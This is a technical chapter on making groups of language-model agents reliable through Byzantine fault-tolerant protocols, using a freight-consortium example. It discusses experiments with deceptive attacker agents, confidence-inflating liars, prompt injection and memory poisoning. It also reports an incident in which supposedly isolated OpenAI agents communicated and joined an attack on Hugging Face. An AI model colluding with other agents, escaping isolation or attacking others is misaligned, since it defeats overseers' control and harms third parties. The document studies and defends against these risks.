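In the freight group's design so far, the agents are language models that only propose entries and judge one another's proposals, while the nodes count votes and order entries with a proven protocol such as PBFT. Since the models can already talk to one another, their developers may wonder why the agents need nodes at all. The agents could discuss who gets the last inspection slot and write down the result once everyone agrees.

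Researchers tested negotiation between models in several experiments in 2025 and 2026. The negotiation often failed even in a game where no agent had a reason to disagree.

### A number game with nothing at stake

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent starts with a random number. In every round, it receives a summary of the previous round with every agent's number and shortened justification, then proposes a number with a public explanation. After seeing the new proposals, it votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

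Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. It is invalid if the agents stop without meeting this condition, and there is no agreement if they run out of rounds. All messages arrive on time, and no agent benefits from any particular number.

If there are no attackers, a short program could reach agreement in one round by having every agent send its starting number to the others and then adopt the smallest. The models have no such rule. They are instructed to look at what most agents are proposing, which doesn't help much in the first round, when the numbers are mostly different.

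Berdoz and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Without attackers, they got these results:

| Runs included | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that attackers might exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |

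Without the warning, Qwen3-14B also reached agreement in about half the time. But besides leaving out the warning, the alternative prompt assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another, so the reassurance may explain part of the difference.

Each setting had 25 runs, which is enough only for rough estimates. A success rate of 60%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. (Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs without attackers, although the 12 settings they describe would make 300.)

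They then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The attackers were told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one attacker made valid agreement much rarer. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely stopped with an invalid result, so the attackers mainly damaged liveness.

The rules of the game probably contributed to the stalls. With four attackers, eight of the 12 agents must vote to stop the game, so one hesitant honest agent can keep it going. One line of the honest agents' instructions also requires all agents to propose the same number, which can't happen if an attacker refuses, although the winning condition further down mentions only honest agents. But the voting threshold doesn't explain why even one attacker did so much harm, because in that case only six of the nine agents had to vote to stop.

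The attackers in the experiment were easier to withstand than real ones, because they used only one strategy and couldn't send conflicting messages to different agents, block messages or forge identities. But both models were small and came from the same family, so a group of frontier models might do much better.

### Larger models and mixed groups

Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. They used 15 honest agents and told the attackers to push the numbers up or down. By the n > 3f rule, a suitable algorithm could have tolerated up to seven attackers alongside the 15 honest agents. The models agreed in seven of ten runs without attackers, but in only one of ten with two attackers and three of ten with four. With six or nine attackers, extending the game from 10 rounds to 30 didn't help.

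Anand and Pappas then put a fixed filter in front of each model. The filter sorts the numbers an agent receives, removes the f smallest and f largest, and passes on the rest. If f is 1 and the numbers are 2, 20, 22, 25 and 49, the model receives only 20, 22 and 25. The filter raised agreement to almost 100%. It still worked when f was 6 and there were fewer than six attackers, so developers would need only an upper limit on the number of attackers.

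The attackers were easy to filter out because they always aimed for extreme values and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could get past it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

Neither version of the game used a frontier model. The evidence on larger models comes from questions with a correct answer. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) let GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on school arithmetic and 4.1 on competition mathematics.

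When a task has a correct answer, agents can converge on it, but in the number game any number is as good as another. The dispute over the inspection slot is more like the number game, except that the haulier and the customs broker both want to win. Ruan and colleagues also allowed only for agents that stop responding, so their results don't show how the same models would handle an agent that lies.

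### Confidence, medians and filters

Three recent methods try to make groups of models more reliable without asking them to negotiate freely. All three are designed for questions with a correct answer, and they differ mainly in who rates the answers.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CP-WBFT, a method that uses each agent's confidence in its own answer. An agent first adopts the answer of a more confident contact. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that answers "2" with confidence 0.80 beats two agents that answer "1" with confidences of 0.60 and 0.40.

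The confidence can come from asking the model or from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. Zheng and colleagues tested both on groups of seven agents, six of which they called Byzantine. When all agents could communicate, the classifier raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. Asking the models raised that share from 70% to 90% on mathematics questions, but only from 26% to 30% on safety questions.

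The supposedly Byzantine agents were weaker models that made honest mistakes, so this result doesn't show that a group can tolerate more liars than the classical limit of two faults among seven nodes, even though it seems to go far beyond it. In the tests that asked for confidence, the weaker model was GPT-3.5-Turbo and the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini, according to the extended 2025 version by Zheng and colleagues. The tests used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models usually got them right and weak models often didn't. The starting figure of 14% is one in seven, as if only the honest agent was right. The tests therefore measured whether confidence could identify a good model among weaker ones, not whether the group could tolerate an agent that lied.

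Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, added a liar that always claimed a confidence of 1.0, which gave every less confident agent a reason to adopt its answer in the first step. In a fully connected group answering 30 commonsense questions, the honest GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. The classifier wouldn't necessarily help the freight group, because each company would have to open its model to the others or report its own reading, which it could falsify.

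*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) instead proposes DecentLLMs, in which worker agents answer a question and separate evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The evaluators share their scores by reliable broadcast, so they all have the same data. Ordinary code then combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give a bad answer 30, 35 and 40 points and two colluding ones each give it 100, the average is 61 but the median is 40.

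DecentLLMs has no leader, so a faulty leader can't delay it. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, it chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. But Jo only simulated the two votes, and assumed that the leader would propose roughly the worst answer that could still pass. The advantage would probably be smaller with an average leader.

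In another test, on a single question, Jo added colluding evaluators to eight honest ones. The group still chose a correct answer with six colluders, but with seven it chose the faulty worker's answer, even though most evaluators were honest. This can happen when evaluators score answers on several criteria, because colluders can all submit identical scores. Honest evaluators disagree about the details, so they pull the median in slightly different directions and partly cancel one another out.

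DecentLLMs also needs a known limit on message delays. The group can't rely on such a limit on the internet, so its broadcasts there would again need more than three nodes per fault. The evaluators also have to recognise good answers, but in Jo's example they gave one wrong answer 83 points and one correct answer only 56.

Lee and colleagues published a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC) in May 2026. In each round, an agent scores its contacts' answers and its own, so a sender's claims about its own confidence don't count. The agent then drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer.

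Dropping contacts could split a sparsely connected network, so SAC has a condition on who communicates with whom. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F + 1 contacts outside it. If all five freight agents communicate with one another, the smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members. Each of them has at least three contacts outside the group, so the condition holds for F = 2.

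Five nodes can normally tolerate only one Byzantine fault, but SAC also has weaker guarantees. Lee and colleagues prove that each agent keeps only answers it rates at least as highly as the lowest-rated answer from a reliable agent, and that at least one agent's information can still reach everyone else. They don't prove that the agents finish with the same answer or a correct one.

SAC did much better than CP-WBFT in their tests. On competition mathematics, with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three attackers, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT, but only to 93% under SAC. Even under SAC, the discussion did more harm than good. Four of the seven agents had answered every question correctly before it began, so a plain majority vote then would have been right every time.

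SAC may help more when some honest agents are weak. On 500 mathematics problems, small Qwen agents in a fully connected group improved from 42% to 55%, and the stronger ones improved from 68% to 72%. However, SAC requires many more model calls. Five agents would need 65 calls for six rounds, compared with five if each answered once.

| Method | Who rates an answer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
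| CP-WBFT | The agent that gave it | Faulty agents are honest about their confidence |
| DecentLLMs | Separate evaluator models | Delays have a known limit, and most evaluators are honest and broadly agree |
| SAC | Every agent that receives it | Agents can recognise good answers, and few enough of their contacts are unreliable |

An overconfident agent can make SAC fail even without an attacker. If it scores its own wrong answer high and its contacts' correct answers low, it drops the answers that could have corrected it. Lee and colleagues name this as a main limitation. They also tested only groups of seven and nine agents, with one type of attacker.

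### Why a model's answer fits a protocol badly

The nodes keep identical copies because they apply fixed rules. But a language model picks each piece of text from a range of likely ones, so it may answer the same question differently the next time.

Suppose a log entry gives the haulier's collection time as "early next week", and each node uses its own company's model to determine the date. A's copy might then show Monday and C's Tuesday, even though both nodes have the same log. A node could also accidentally appear to equivocate. If B's node signs "Monday", restarts, runs its model again and signs "Tuesday", the other nodes have the same evidence against B as if the conflict were deliberate.

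The companies can prevent both problems by asking a model only once and recording its answer. B's node should save the answer before signing it, and the log should contain the date itself, so that no other node has to interpret the phrase.

Models also change their answers after reading other agents' responses. Ruan and colleagues describe three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the first agent notices a mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. Accepting the first majority would have given the wrong answer, 17. In their tests, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer to 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions after seeing other agents' answers, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer.

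Revising answers can be useful before a vote, but a protocol needs each vote to stay fixed once a node has sent it. Ruan and colleagues' system, Aegean, waits until enough agents agree and their agreement has remained stable. The freight group could let the agents discuss an entry first and then have each node sign one final judgement.

Nodes count matching messages, but two messages can mean the same thing without matching. A node treats "B collects 40 pallets on Tuesday" and "The haulier will pick up forty pallets on Tuesday" as different entries. If four honest agents word the same promise in four ways, no version gets a quorum.

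Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify agreement on meaning. Their protocol converts each agent's answer and reasoning into a list of numbers called an embedding, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then looks for a quorum of texts whose embeddings are close together. The protocol measures distance as the angle between two embeddings, and it accepted distances of up to 0.65 radians.

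Honest explanations varied too much for embeddings to detect attacks reliably. A tenth of them were more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while typical attacks were only 0.58 to 0.85 radians away. Attackers could therefore give misleading reasons for the right verdict and still be closer to the centre than some honest agents. With a threshold that rejected 5% of honest explanations, the embeddings caught at most 8% of attacks. A simpler check of word use caught between 38% and 80%.

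Xu and Ounis had more success with a stricter output format, which cut the spread of honest explanations by a factor of about 20 and left the attacks as far away as before. This suits the freight group well because its agents can fill in fixed fields for the company, action, quantity, place and time, and the nodes can compare those fields exactly. Any free-text explanation can go in a separate field that doesn't affect the vote.

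The same project also shows that a fixed rule can easily go wrong. In one case, eight honest agents voted five to three that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two attackers then sided with the minority, tying the vote at five to five. The protocol's published tie-break favoured "support", and the five texts on that side were similar enough to form a quorum, so the protocol certified the honest minority's opinion. Xu and Ounis fixed this with four lines of code that require a clear lead.

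### Four correct copies of a wrong entry

Even if every message matches, the content can be false. Suppose containers of batteries have needed a fire-safety inspection since Monday, and container 7 is full of batteries. On Wednesday the customs broker's agent, D, reads an outdated web page and proposes the entry "container 7, no inspection needed". A node votes for an entry only if its company's agent approves it, and a quorum is any four of the five nodes.

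| Agent | Source | Judgement | What its node does |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Outdated page | Proposes the entry | Votes for it and records it |
| A | The same page | Approves | Votes for it and records it |
| B | The same page | Approves | Votes for it and records it |
| C | A data supplier's copy of the page | Approves | Votes for it and records it |
| E | Monday's official notice | Would reject it | Offline for a software update |

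The four working nodes have a quorum, so they all record that container 7 needs no inspection. The record satisfies agreement because their copies match, validity because they recorded the value all four supported, and termination because they finished on time. The only fault is E's absence, which a group of five can tolerate.

When E's node comes back online, it receives the four signatures and must record the same false entry. The insurer's agent can propose a correction, but the lorry may have left by then. E's node couldn't have prevented the mistake by staying online, because the other four votes are enough.

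*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a similar example from cloud computing. An agent misunderstands a folder name and proposes deleting a database's only usable backups. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so a consensus protocol would carry it out on every machine.

Whether fault tolerance failed here depends on what counts as a fault. If only nodes can be faulty, the freight group had one fault and stayed within its limit. If an agent that approves a false entry is also faulty, the group had four faulty agents plus the missing node, and no protocol for five participants tolerates that many faults. Lee and colleagues use the broader definition, which also treats an honest agent with a wrong answer as Byzantine. Their guarantees therefore hold only if few agents are wrong at the same time, which is a strong assumption when models tend to share errors.

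### What the nodes can take over from the models

In He and Yu's system, models judge proposals but fixed code makes the final decision. An agent proposing a change submits the exact change and a signed record of what it observed. Several other models examine the proposal, each with a role such as security or database administration. They can read the relevant data but can't change anything. The code requires a mixture of model families and roles, requires more support for riskier changes, and lets certain roles veto a change. A separate gate checks the signatures before the change takes effect.

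On 500 test scenarios, this reduced the share of unsafe changes that got through to 0.3%, from 18.5% with one model. The checks typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. These figures come from He and Yu's own prototype and scenarios, and leave out the ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest. Their gate also runs on one trusted machine, which the freight companies don't have. The companies would have to run the gate's rules on all five nodes and use consensus to decide which approved change comes first.

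Which proposals a group of models accepts depends on the rule for combining their judgements as well as on the models. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had three Claude Sonnet 4.5 modules and three GPT-4 modules assess the same six proposals. The models had designed one of the rules for combining their assessments. It accepted two proposals, then three after a single controlled change. The trial ran only once and included no attackers, so it doesn't show which rule was better.

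Moving the agreement itself from the models to the nodes solves some of the problems in these experiments, but not all:

| Problem | With nodes running the protocol |
|---|---|
| Agents can't settle on one of several acceptable options | Solved, because the log puts one claim first |
| Agents miscount votes or don't know when to stop | Solved, because the nodes count |
| An agent changes its mind after the decision | Solved, because the entry stays until the group records a correction |
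| Honest agents word the same entry differently | Solved if entries have fixed fields |
| Too few agents approve an entry | Remains, so the group needs a default |
| Several agents believe the same false source | Remains |
| Hidden instructions in a document mislead several agents | Remains |
| An agent approves false entries on purpose | Remains |

The solutions still depend on the protocol's limits on faults and delays. Hidden instructions are a particular danger because every agent has to read a proposal to judge it. He and Yu warn that text in the proposal or its evidence could lead the models to approve it. This attack doesn't work on a node that only compares fields and signatures.

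Slow models can also cause nodes to replace one working leader after another if the nodes start their timers before the agents have finished judging. In Ruan and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. The freight group can avoid these needless leader changes by collecting the agents' signed judgements first and starting the timer only when an entry is ready for the nodes to vote on.

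The companies can add rules about evidence to guard against false entries, but these have gaps too. If they had required two different sources for container 7, the supplier's copy would have counted as the second. They could instead give the insurer's agent a veto over inspection entries, like the vetoes in He and Yu's system. The false entry would then have waited until E's node came back online, along with every correct inspection entry.

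## Agents that deviate on purpose, and holding them to account

All the guarantees so far assume that enough nodes follow the protocol. But each freight company controls its own node and can change the software if honest participation costs more than it brings in. An honest company may also discover that an intruder has its signing key. The group therefore has to make cooperation worthwhile and be able to identify and remove members that cheat.

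### When every owner gains by staying silent

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even if they would do better by breaking it, while rational ones break it whenever that increases their net benefit. Byzantine participants may do anything, whether or not they gain from it. Classical fault tolerance treats everyone who deviates as Byzantine and assumes that only a few do. Aiyer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic when every participant may gain by deviating.

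Suppose each accepted entry is worth 10 credits to each of the five freight companies. Checking an entry costs a company 2 credits, mostly for running its agent, and voting costs another 1. An entry needs four votes, so A's result depends on how many of the other four companies vote:

| Other companies that vote | A checks and votes | A withholds its vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
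| 2 or fewer | −3 | 0 |

If all five companies vote, each could gain 3 credits by withholding its vote, since the other four votes are enough. But if two companies do this, the entry fails. Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no company gains by changing its behaviour alone. Either four companies vote and the fifth free-rides, or nobody votes. Free-riding uses up the group's margin for faults. If one of the four voters then crashes, the group can't add entries to the record, even though it was supposed to survive one fault.

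The companies could pay 4 credits from a common fund to everyone who voted for an accepted entry. If the other four vote, A would then get 11 credits for checking and voting, and 10 for withholding its vote. However, it would get 13 for voting without checking, so the payment may just lead companies to approve entries unchecked instead of withholding their votes.

*Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar game, in which only voters are rewarded and every rational participant loses if the group accepts a false entry. In one equilibrium, nobody checks or votes, because a single vote takes effort and achieves nothing by itself.

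A good equilibrium also exists if the reward is large enough, false entries are costly enough, and there are more rational participants than required votes. Suppose there are seven participants, including one attacker, and a proposal needs five votes. Four participants are supposed to check each proposal, and the other three vote blindly. Even if the attacker is one of the four, a false entry gets at most four votes, from the attacker and the three blind voters. If an honest checker also voted blindly, the entry could pass, so each honest checker has a reason to keep checking.

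This result doesn't cover the freight group's four-of-five rule, because one attacker would leave exactly four rational participants. The model also assumes that every message arrives on time.

### Making cooperation the selfish choice

Aiyer and colleagues redesigned PBFT so that a rational owner has no reason to break the protocol. Nodes take turns proposing entries, so each has a reason to keep the record going. During a node's turn, the others can accept its proposal or record a timeout, but can't substitute their own. If a node fails to send an expected message, its peers ignore it until it does. Falsely claiming a timeout saves no bandwidth, because the timeout message is as long as the longest possible proposal.

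The design needs 3f + 2 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine nodes, one more than usual, because the protocol excludes the proposer from the steps that complete its turn. This avoids a conflict of interest, since a slow proposer wants the group to adopt its entry while the other nodes want to move on to the next turn. The five freight nodes are just enough to tolerate one Byzantine node. The prototype handled 15 requests per second, which is plenty for dock bookings.

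Aiyer and colleagues prove that no owner gains by deviating alone, assuming that the benefit of taking part far outweighs the burden. If that stops being true for an owner, the owner will drop out, which can halt the record but can't make the copies conflict.

Their model counts owners who collude as Byzantine. If the haulier and the warehouse could both profit by keeping a rival's bookings out of the record, the other developers should therefore put B and C in the same fail-prone set, even if the two companies share no technology. The proof covers only the protocol's messages, so it doesn't show that owners have any reason to make their agents read an entry before approving it.

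### Nodes that turn faulty later

A company's agent or node may change even if the company's incentives stay the same. In *Practical byzantine fault tolerance and proactive recovery*, Castro and Liskov (2002) name software bugs, operator mistakes and attacks as causes of Byzantine faults, and any of these can happen after the group has agreed on its fail-prone sets.

AI agents can also deviate because they remember what they read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. One attack in the survey planted false memories just by sending the agent queries, and 98.2% of the insertions succeeded, though planting a memory is only the first step towards causing harm. None of the benchmarks Chu reviewed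 tests attacks that build up across sessions, so developers have little evidence of how well their agents would resist one.

Injected instructions can make B's agent propose or approve false entries in the record, but the node won't equivocate if the agent can't control it. A model update can have the same effect on several agents at once if they share a supplier. An attacker with a stolen key can sign conflicting votes from another machine while the company's own node keeps working normally.

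The changes can also turn a wise node into a naive one. If agent 2 crashes in the five-agent example, the other four still form a guild, so they can use every service. If a thief then obtains agent 4's key, agent 1 becomes naive and agents 3 and 5 fall to depth 1, which leaves no guild. This happens without anyone editing a trust list, and no node gets a warning.

Undetected faults also accumulate. Suppose each of five nodes has a 2% chance of being compromised in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised is 0.4% after one month, but 29% after a year if nobody finds and repairs the damage. If the companies reinstalled every node from a clean copy each month and gave it a new key, the chance of at least two being compromised at the same time during the year would fall to about 4.5%. This helps only if reinstalling removes the intruder and fixes the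 weakness that let them in. Reinstalling doesn't repair an agent's corrupted memory, which the companies would have to inspect or restore separately.

### Whether agents fail independently

The calculation above assumes that when one node is compromised, others don't become more likely to be compromised. That may not be true of agents that can influence one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

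This is a strong reason to keep all the agents that one company runs in the same fail-prone set, even if the company says it has isolated them. Multiplying the agents' small individual failure probabilities would have made a joint failure of hundreds of them look practically impossible.

The incident doesn't show how agents from different developers would behave, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in its own tests. The freight agents have different owners, instructions and infrastructure, so they may be less likely to join one another in breaking the rules. But they have to communicate to do their work, and Chu warns that a compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to peers that trust it. The group can reduce this risk by having agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text wherever possible. If two agents need to negotiate in free text, the other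 developers have reason to consider that the two might fail together.

### Two signatures that expose a liar

Suppose the freight group has grown to seven companies, A to G, and tolerates two faulty nodes. An entry needs five matching votes. Each vote contains the entry's position in the log, the number of the current leader, the entry's fingerprint and the node's signature.

If C signs one vote for the haulier's claim to position 41 and another for the broker's claim, with the same leader number in both, the two votes prove, even to someone outside the group, that C equivocated. The leader number is necessary because an honest node may have to vote for a different entry after a change of leader.

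If the record splits under one leader, there must be a full set of votes for each claim:

| Claim | Nodes that signed |
|---|---|
| Haulier's | A, B, C, D, E |
| Broker's | C, D, E, F, G |

Any two sets of five nodes out of seven share at least three:

5 + 5 − 7 = 3

C, D and E signed both claims, so all three are exposed. A, B, F and G each signed only one. With n = 3f + 1 nodes and quorums of 2f + 1, the number exposed is at least

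2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

A split always exposes more than f nodes, the most the group assumed could be faulty, because f liars aren't enough to cause one.

With separate trust lists, quorums can overlap in fewer nodes. For example, conflicting certificates from agent 3's quorum {2, 3, 4} and agent 5's quorum {1, 3, 5} would expose only agent 3, the only node in both.

### Liars who never sign two votes under one leader

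Dishonest nodes can also split the record during a change of leader, without signing conflicting votes under the same leader. Suppose A, B, C, D and E sign the final votes for the haulier's claim, and A records it. F and G have heard nothing because of a network delay. A new leader takes over and asks C, D, E, F and G to report any entry they have already committed to. All five report none, but C, D and E are lying. The leader then proposes the broker's claim, and all five approve it.

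*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to identify the liars in a version of PBFT with signed messages. An investigator compares the nodes that signed the final votes for the haulier's claim with those that sent reports to the new leader. C, D and E appear in both groups, so they committed to an entry and then denied it. The leader had to attach the reports to its proposal, so the investigator needs a copy of that proposal from only one honest node.

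The message must come from the first later leader under whom the group could approve a different entry. After that, even honest nodes may change their commitments, and later messages may no longer reveal the lie. Nodes should therefore keep the records of leader changes even after the entries are final.

For PBFT with signed messages, Sheng and colleagues prove that this method identifies at least f + 1 faulty nodes as long as no more than 2f are faulty. With seven nodes, f is 2, so the method identifies at least three faulty nodes if the record splits and no more than four are faulty. If five are faulty, the record may still split, but no method can guarantee identifying even one of them.

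Small differences in a protocol can destroy this evidence without affecting how the protocol performs or how many faults it tolerates. Sheng and colleagues compared several variants, including three of HotStuff, a later leader-based protocol whose votes may contain extra information about earlier rounds. With seven nodes, a split would have these results:

| Protocol variant | Faulty nodes it can expose | Honest nodes whose records the investigator needs |
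|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 3 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include the number of an earlier round | 3 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include only a fingerprint of the earlier evidence | 3 | 3 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | 1 | – |
| PBFT with shared secret codes | 0 | – |

The last variant authenticates messages with a secret that the sender and the recipient share. The recipient knows the message is genuine but can't prove it to anyone else, because the recipient could have produced the same authentication code. The reliable broadcast that Cachin and Tackmann adapted has a similar problem, since it doesn't use signatures either. The protocol works without signatures, but the freight nodes should sign their echoes and readies so that they have evidence if something goes wrong.

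### What signatures cannot prove

A signature shows which key approved a message. It doesn't settle several questions that matter in a dispute:

| Event | What the other companies can prove | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| C signs two conflicting votes | C's key signed both | Whether the company, a thief or a bug was responsible |
| C doesn't answer a private question from A | Nothing | Whether C received the question |
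| C's vote arrives after the deadline | C sent the vote | Whether C or the network was slow |
| C reports 40 pallets when only 38 arrived | C made the report | How many pallets arrived |

Aiyer and colleagues describe silence as a case of "he said/she said", because a third party can't tell whether C ignored A or A invented the complaint. In their solution, A posts its request to the shared log, so neither can lie about whether A made it, and the nodes forward it to C. If C doesn't answer before the deadline, the nodes record that no response arrived. C may have missed the deadline because its connection failed, so the deadline has to be long. In the prototype, a node waits a week before giving up on an unresponsive peer.

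Each node also keeps a list of peers it considers faulty and attaches the list to its proposals. Once a peer appears on the lists of f + 1 different nodes, everyone stops communicating with it. At least one of those nodes must be non-Byzantine, so f Byzantine nodes can't exclude a peer by themselves. With separate trust lists, the equivalent of f + 1 nodes would be one of a node's kernels.

*GRANDPA* (2020), a protocol for finalizing blocks in a blockchain, is stricter about silence. If two conflicting blocks become final, an investigator asks the nodes involved to justify their votes and treats any that fail to answer when required as Byzantine. The procedure is designed for a synchronous network, so on the internet an honest node might be treated as Byzantine because it was offline. The freight companies should therefore have a person confirm that the node could receive the question.

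None of these methods can establish how many pallets arrived. *Trust Without Trusting*, written by a company that sells trust infrastructure for agents, calls this kind of difficulty the oracle problem, in which whoever measures the facts can misreport them. It proposes publishing the data so that everyone can repeat the measurement. That works for counting endorsements, but nobody can recount pallets from a log. The companies would need independent evidence, such as a weighbridge ticket, and a person to resolve disagreements.

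### Excluding a peer

If only one of the seven nodes has equivocated, the other six can use the log to exclude it. One of them posts the two conflicting votes as an entry, and every node checks the signatures. The exclusion then takes effect at an agreed later position, such as 60, so all nodes decide each entry under the same membership.

*Hamava* (2024) describes a protocol that lets nodes request to join or leave while the system is running. Once a quorum of existing nodes has received the request, every correct node applies the change in the same round. An agent that cheats is unlikely to ask to leave, so the freight group would need a rule that a valid proof of equivocation replaces the request.

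*Efficient and Modular Consensus-Free Reconfiguration for Fault-Tolerant Storage* (Alchieri, Bessani and colleagues, 2016) describes a shared register whose servers can join and leave without consensus. This design would suit a record that contains only spending limits. A group that already keeps an ordered log can record membership changes in it.

Excluding a member may also reduce how many further faults the group can tolerate. If the original five-company group removes C, the remaining four can still tolerate one Byzantine fault with a quorum of three. But the BAR protocol needs five nodes to tolerate one Byzantine fault, so the group might have to rely on penalties in the contract to discourage selfish behaviour. Removing a second company would leave three nodes, too few to tolerate any Byzantine faults.

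If every quorum must include a particular node, the other nodes can't remove it through the log. Under the compiled rule for the five-agent example, every quorum includes agent 3. If agent 3 equivocates, the others can prove it, but they can't record its exclusion without its vote. The developers need to agree outside the log on how to handle that case.

### Changing trust lists without splitting the record

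Developers may want to change their fail-prone sets without excluding anyone. If nodes use separate lists, it isn't enough for the old lists and the new lists each to pass B3, because some nodes may switch before others. The lists are fixed in Cachin and Tackmann's model, so the following example is derived from B3.

Suppose each of the five original companies allows for the failure of any one other node. A's developer then wants to allow for B, D and E failing together, or C and E failing together. The developers of B, D and E agree to treat C as completely reliable, which keeps the new lists compatible. But if A switches first, its new quorum {A, C} shares only C with B's old quorum {B, C, D, E}, so C can get A and B to record different entries.

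The problem doesn't occur if B, D and E switch first. Their old and new lists are both compatible with A's old list, and A can switch safely once all three have finished. Alternatively, the group can put the new lists in the log and have every node start using them at position 60. A node that is behind will use the old lists through position 59 and then switch, however late it gets there. If the group runs on a compiled rule, all nodes can replace it at the same position.

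An open network has no shared log of trust lists, so its operators can't coordinate a change this way. *Federated Byzantine Quorum Systems (Extended Version)* (2018) shows that Bracha's broadcast can still work when servers lie about their trust choices, if the correct servers' quorums overlap suitably.

### Repairing a fork

A fork is harder to deal with than a single equivocating node, because the nodes that didn't equivocate may have too few votes to record a repair in the log. In the seven-company example, C, D and E are exposed, which leaves A, B, F and G. The old rule requires five votes, so these four can't exclude the exposed nodes unless one of them cooperates. The four also can't all continue from their current logs, because A and B have the haulier's claim at position 41 while F and G have the broker's.

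The companies should first stop their agents from acting on entries at or after position 41. Each node then publishes its copy of the log and the signatures it relied on to accept the entries. The operators find the last position at which all the copies match, which is 40, and check the conflicting certificates to identify the nodes that signed both. They should also replace any keys that an intruder might have, or the restarted log could split again.

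A new group of A, B, F and G would need three votes, but each version of the log has the support of only two. The signatures can't break the tie, because each claim received a valid set of five. The companies need a rule in their contract, or someone they have authorised to decide.

Not every entry after position 40 needs a decision. Sheng and colleagues mention an earlier protocol with a layer that merges conflicting histories, and how easily the freight entries merge depends on their type:

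| Entries in the two versions | Repair |
|---|---|
| Different pallet scans | Keep all of them |
| Two payments that together overdraw an account | Decide which payment stands, or have the account's owner cover both |
| Two claims to one inspection slot | Give the slot to one company and compensate the other |
| A clearance in one version and its withdrawal in the other | Hold the goods until customs confirms their status |

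The rule also has to allow for irreversible actions. If the haulier's lorry has already been through the inspection bay, giving the slot to the broker would only make the record less accurate. The contract could let a claim stand if its holder has used it in good faith, and entitle the other party to compensation. The group would then have to establish what happened at the port, which may take longer than comparing signatures.

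The restarted log should begin with an entry containing the new membership, the chosen resolution and fingerprints of both old versions. All the remaining companies should sign this entry. Keeping both versions lets the companies pay compensation later and gives anyone wrongly blamed a chance to challenge the decision.

### Who answers for the agent

Removing a node protects the record but doesn't compensate anyone. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a trusted authority controls admission and ties each node to a real person or organisation. The group can then impose penalties outside the protocol, such as fines. The protocol stays safe and makes progress without them, but penalties can deter behaviour that it can't prevent, such as lying about pallets.

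The simplest arrangement for the freight group is to make each company responsible to the others for everything its node signs and its agent proposes. The other companies can't inspect the haulier's model, hosting or key storage, but the haulier can choose its suppliers and seek repayment from them if they are at fault. A company that reports a stolen key promptly might pay less than one that waits, which would give it a reason not to hide the theft. In either case, the group should stop accepting the key immediately, since votes from a thief are as dangerous as votes from a dishonest owner.

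Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies approve a false entry. If D proposed it and A, B and C approved it without checking, making D pay for everything would encourage the others to keep approving blindly. Making all four pay would give each a reason to check, but also a reason to withhold its vote when unsure. The companies could charge D most of the cost and the other three a smaller share, and pay for votes on valid entries.

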